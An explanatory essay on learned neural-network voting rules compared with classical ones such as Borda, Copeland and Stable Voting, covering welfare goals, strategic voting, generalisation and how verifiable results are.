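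For this goal, however, theory already gives the best rule, which scores each position on the ballot by the average utility of the items voters put there. If each voter divides one unit of utility at random among three items, the averages are 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18. These produce the same ranking as awarding 3, 1 and 0 points, whereas Borda awards 2, 1 and 0. If six judges rank A, B, C and four rank B, C, A, then B beats A by 14 to 12 under Borda, but the two tie at 18 under the 3–1–0 rule.

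In Anil and Bao's test, the network named the top candidate 69 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the theoretically best rule. The network didn't necessarily produce more welfare, because the theoretical rule maximises average utility rather than the chance of naming the top candidate.

Many other goals have no known formula of this kind. Anil and Bao also trained networks on a measure of welfare that accounts for inequality between voters, and these named the best candidate about 65 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for Borda. This is better evidence for learned rules, though it depends on real utilities resembling the simulated ones. Anil and Bao didn't examine the worst case, and they warn against relying on such networks until someone has.

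### Voters who misreport

Voters who know the rule may vote strategically. In the example with ten judges, if three of the six who prefer A falsely rank B last, Borda picks A by 12 to 11. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) measured how easy this is by training over 100,000 networks to each cast one dishonest ballot. The elections had 5 to 21 voters, 3 to 6 candidates and one of eight voting rules. The networks had only partial information about the other votes.

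Borda was among the easiest rules to exploit, even for a network that knew only which candidate won each pair. This matters for Bradley–Terry too, because Bradley–Terry ranks candidates in the same order as Borda when every pair has the same number of votes. The most resistant rules overall were Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, and Split Cycle, which ignores the narrowest majority in every cycle. When voters and candidates were points on a plane, even the best networks couldn't gain from lying under either rule. Instant runoff resisted networks with limited information but not a manipulator who knew every ballot. Holliday and colleagues tested only one dishonest voter at a time and leave groups of dishonest voters for later work.

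A learned rule can be trained against such attacks. Li and colleagues train two networks together. The first alters each voter's ballot to get that voter a better result, and the second learns to choose good winners from the altered ballots. The designer decides how much information the first network receives, from one voter's own preferences to everyone's. No reasonable rule for three or more candidates is completely immune to manipulation, but this training can reduce what voters gain from it. The training prepares the rule only for the manipulations that the first network finds.

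If organisers retrained a voting network on past ballots, voters could also vote to influence how it aggregates later ballots. An and Du describe similar behaviour in repeated auctions, where bidders can bid to influence the seller's future rules.

### A stated goal against a guarantee

Learned rules make most sense when an organiser can state the goal as a number and faces thousands of similar decisions. For a service that recommends films to groups, the goal is average satisfaction, and one odd choice does little harm. Matone and colleagues give recommender systems as a case where a less explainable rule may be acceptable, although they agree that people should often run a known rule directly.

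It may also not be worth requiring a voting rule to satisfy an axiom in every case, because rules that break an axiom in theory may rarely break it in practice. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) therefore measures how often rules for electing committees break axioms on different kinds of votes. An and Du report that networks in that work could be trained to break fewer axioms on a chosen population than classical rules do.

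But a low failure rate doesn't help the people in the election where the rule fails. If a committee awards one large grant a year, a rule that ignores a unanimous preference in one case out of a thousand has no compensating benefit unless its choices in the other 999 are noticeably better. There is little evidence that they are when the goal is to satisfy a list of axioms, because Stable Voting does about as well as the best network. Someone must also decide which axioms to include and how much each counts, and voters may find it harder to dispute a weight in a loss function than a written rule.

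### Adapting to one group of voters

Training can fit a network to one kind of voter, but this makes the network less predictable with other kinds. Matone and colleagues trained networks on impartial-culture votes and tested them on other kinds. The Copeland network remained almost perfect. The Borda network's average error rose from 0.028 to 0.109 on real preference data and to 0.135 when the candidates lay on a line, such as the political spectrum from left to right. Giving all 11 candidates an equal chance would produce an error of only about 0.165, yet Matone and colleagues say their networks generalise very effectively.

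Anil and Bao had better results. Their networks copied known rules more accurately on three real datasets, including people's rankings of sushi, than on the simulated elections, probably because the real elections were less close. Unfamiliar votes don't always make a network less accurate, but an organiser can't tell in advance which ones will, whereas the Borda count works the same way on any set of rankings.

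### A result that losers can check

Hornischer and Terzopoulou give an example election with eight voters and five items in which their best network elects A alone, with outputs of 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B. A and B tie 4 to 4 head to head. B beats each of the other three items, while A only ties with one of them. B also wins the Borda count by 21 to 20, and Copeland and Stable Voting elect B too. Hornischer and Terzopoulou defend the network's choice by noting that three voters put A first and two put it second. But one voter put B first and five put it second.

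B's supporters could rerun the network and get the same two numbers, but they would still have no explanation of the result to examine or dispute. They might also suspect the organiser of training several networks and keeping one that favoured A. Publishing the weights before anyone votes would remove that suspicion, but it would not explain the decision.

This objection is weaker when people can check the answer without understanding the network. Finding the Kemeny ranking is slow with many items, but Anil and Bao's best network named the Kemeny winner 94 percent of the time. If a network proposed a full ranking, anyone could count how many votes agree with it and try to find a ranking that does better. The network would only speed up the search, and people would still use the written rule to choose between rankings.

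Training can also produce a rule simple enough to write down. In *Optimizing Voting Rules for Social Welfare and Beyond*, Armstrong, Kabra and Mattei offer a website and a software package that take a goal and a set of votes and search for the best points to award for each position on a ballot. The result is a short list of numbers, such as 3, 1 and 0, which organisers can publish before the vote and a losing candidate can use to check the count by hand.
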